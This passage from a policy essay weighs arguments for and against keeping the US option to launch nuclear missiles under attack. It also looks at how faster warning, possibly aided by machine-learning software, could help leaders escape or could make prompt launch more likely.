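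The policy also affects the other side's deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans to destroy Russian or Chinese missiles encourage those countries to launch early in a crisis. Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, but not necessarily to end it. The analyst Ankit Panda told Breaking Defense (2026) that the United States would keep the capability to limit damage against Russia or China, but was postponing the problem of doing so against both at once. If Colby's change goes ahead, this reason for prompt launch will have less official support.

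Defenders of prompt launch also argue that leaders are vulnerable. A president who expects to die in ten minutes may want to give an order while they still can, and may distrust backups that have never been through a nuclear attack. Chambers and colleagues want to relieve this fear by making the command system more survivable, which critics of prompt launch also support. Until that is done, keeping the option of prompt launch protects against the failure of everything else.

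Presidents have their own interest in keeping the option to launch under attack. They can always decline to use it, but if they give it up, they can't get it back during an attack. Chambers and colleagues warn against both launching without justification and deciding too slowly when a launch would have helped. Presidents of both parties have kept the option, presumably after seeing secret analysis, and this is weak evidence in its favor. A president who gave it up could be blamed for weakening deterrence, and Knight-Boyle doubts that any president would willingly limit their own authority.

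Whether prompt launch is worth keeping depends on two small probabilities that nobody can measure well. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, because officers have caught every past false alarm before it reached a presidential decision. Critics are just as confident that submarines would deter the kind of attack prompt launch is meant for. If both are right, the choice depends on whether prompt launch raises the risk of a mistaken launch more than it lowers the risk of an attack.

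### Faster warning without a deadline

Someone who accepts the critics' argument can still want faster characterization, because presidents may never give up prompt launch, and changing the policy could take years. In the meantime, an extra minute would help when the time to decide is short. Falcone and colleagues themselves expect machine learning to relieve some of the pressure from growing volumes of sensor data, although they worry about errors and overconfidence.

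If the president is willing to wait, faster characterization adds little time to deliberate. An extra minute lengthens a two-hour window by less than 1 percent. But that minute can still help people and aircraft escape. Chambers and colleagues note that better warning would improve the president's chances of leaving a targeted location. A helicopter flying at 240 kilometers an hour covers 4 kilometers a minute, so one extra minute could determine whether its passengers survive a nuclear explosion. Bomber crews and command aircraft could also use that minute to take off.

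Faster warning and a policy of waiting work best together in an attack on both the silos and Washington. The policy removes the silo deadline but leaves the president in danger at minute 12. Faster warning could help the president, or a successor and a command aircraft, get away in time, and a quick provisional alarm would be enough for this. The surviving leader would then have hours to decide, which neither measure could provide alone.

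After the first explosions, leaders would need to know who had attacked, what had been destroyed and which forces remained. Chambers and colleagues recommend preparing for this assessment in advance, because it would draw on many sources besides the warning sensors. Software that combined those sources could save more time at this stage than in the first half hour, when it often has to wait for a missile to come into view. Analysts would also have time to check the software's results before the president relied on them.

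The measures conflict if officials treat faster software as a reason not to change the launch policy. A president who has a confident assessment at minute 5 may find launching under attack more acceptable than one who is still waiting at minute 15. Better warning could then make a prompt launch more likely, even though the president would have more time to decide against it.
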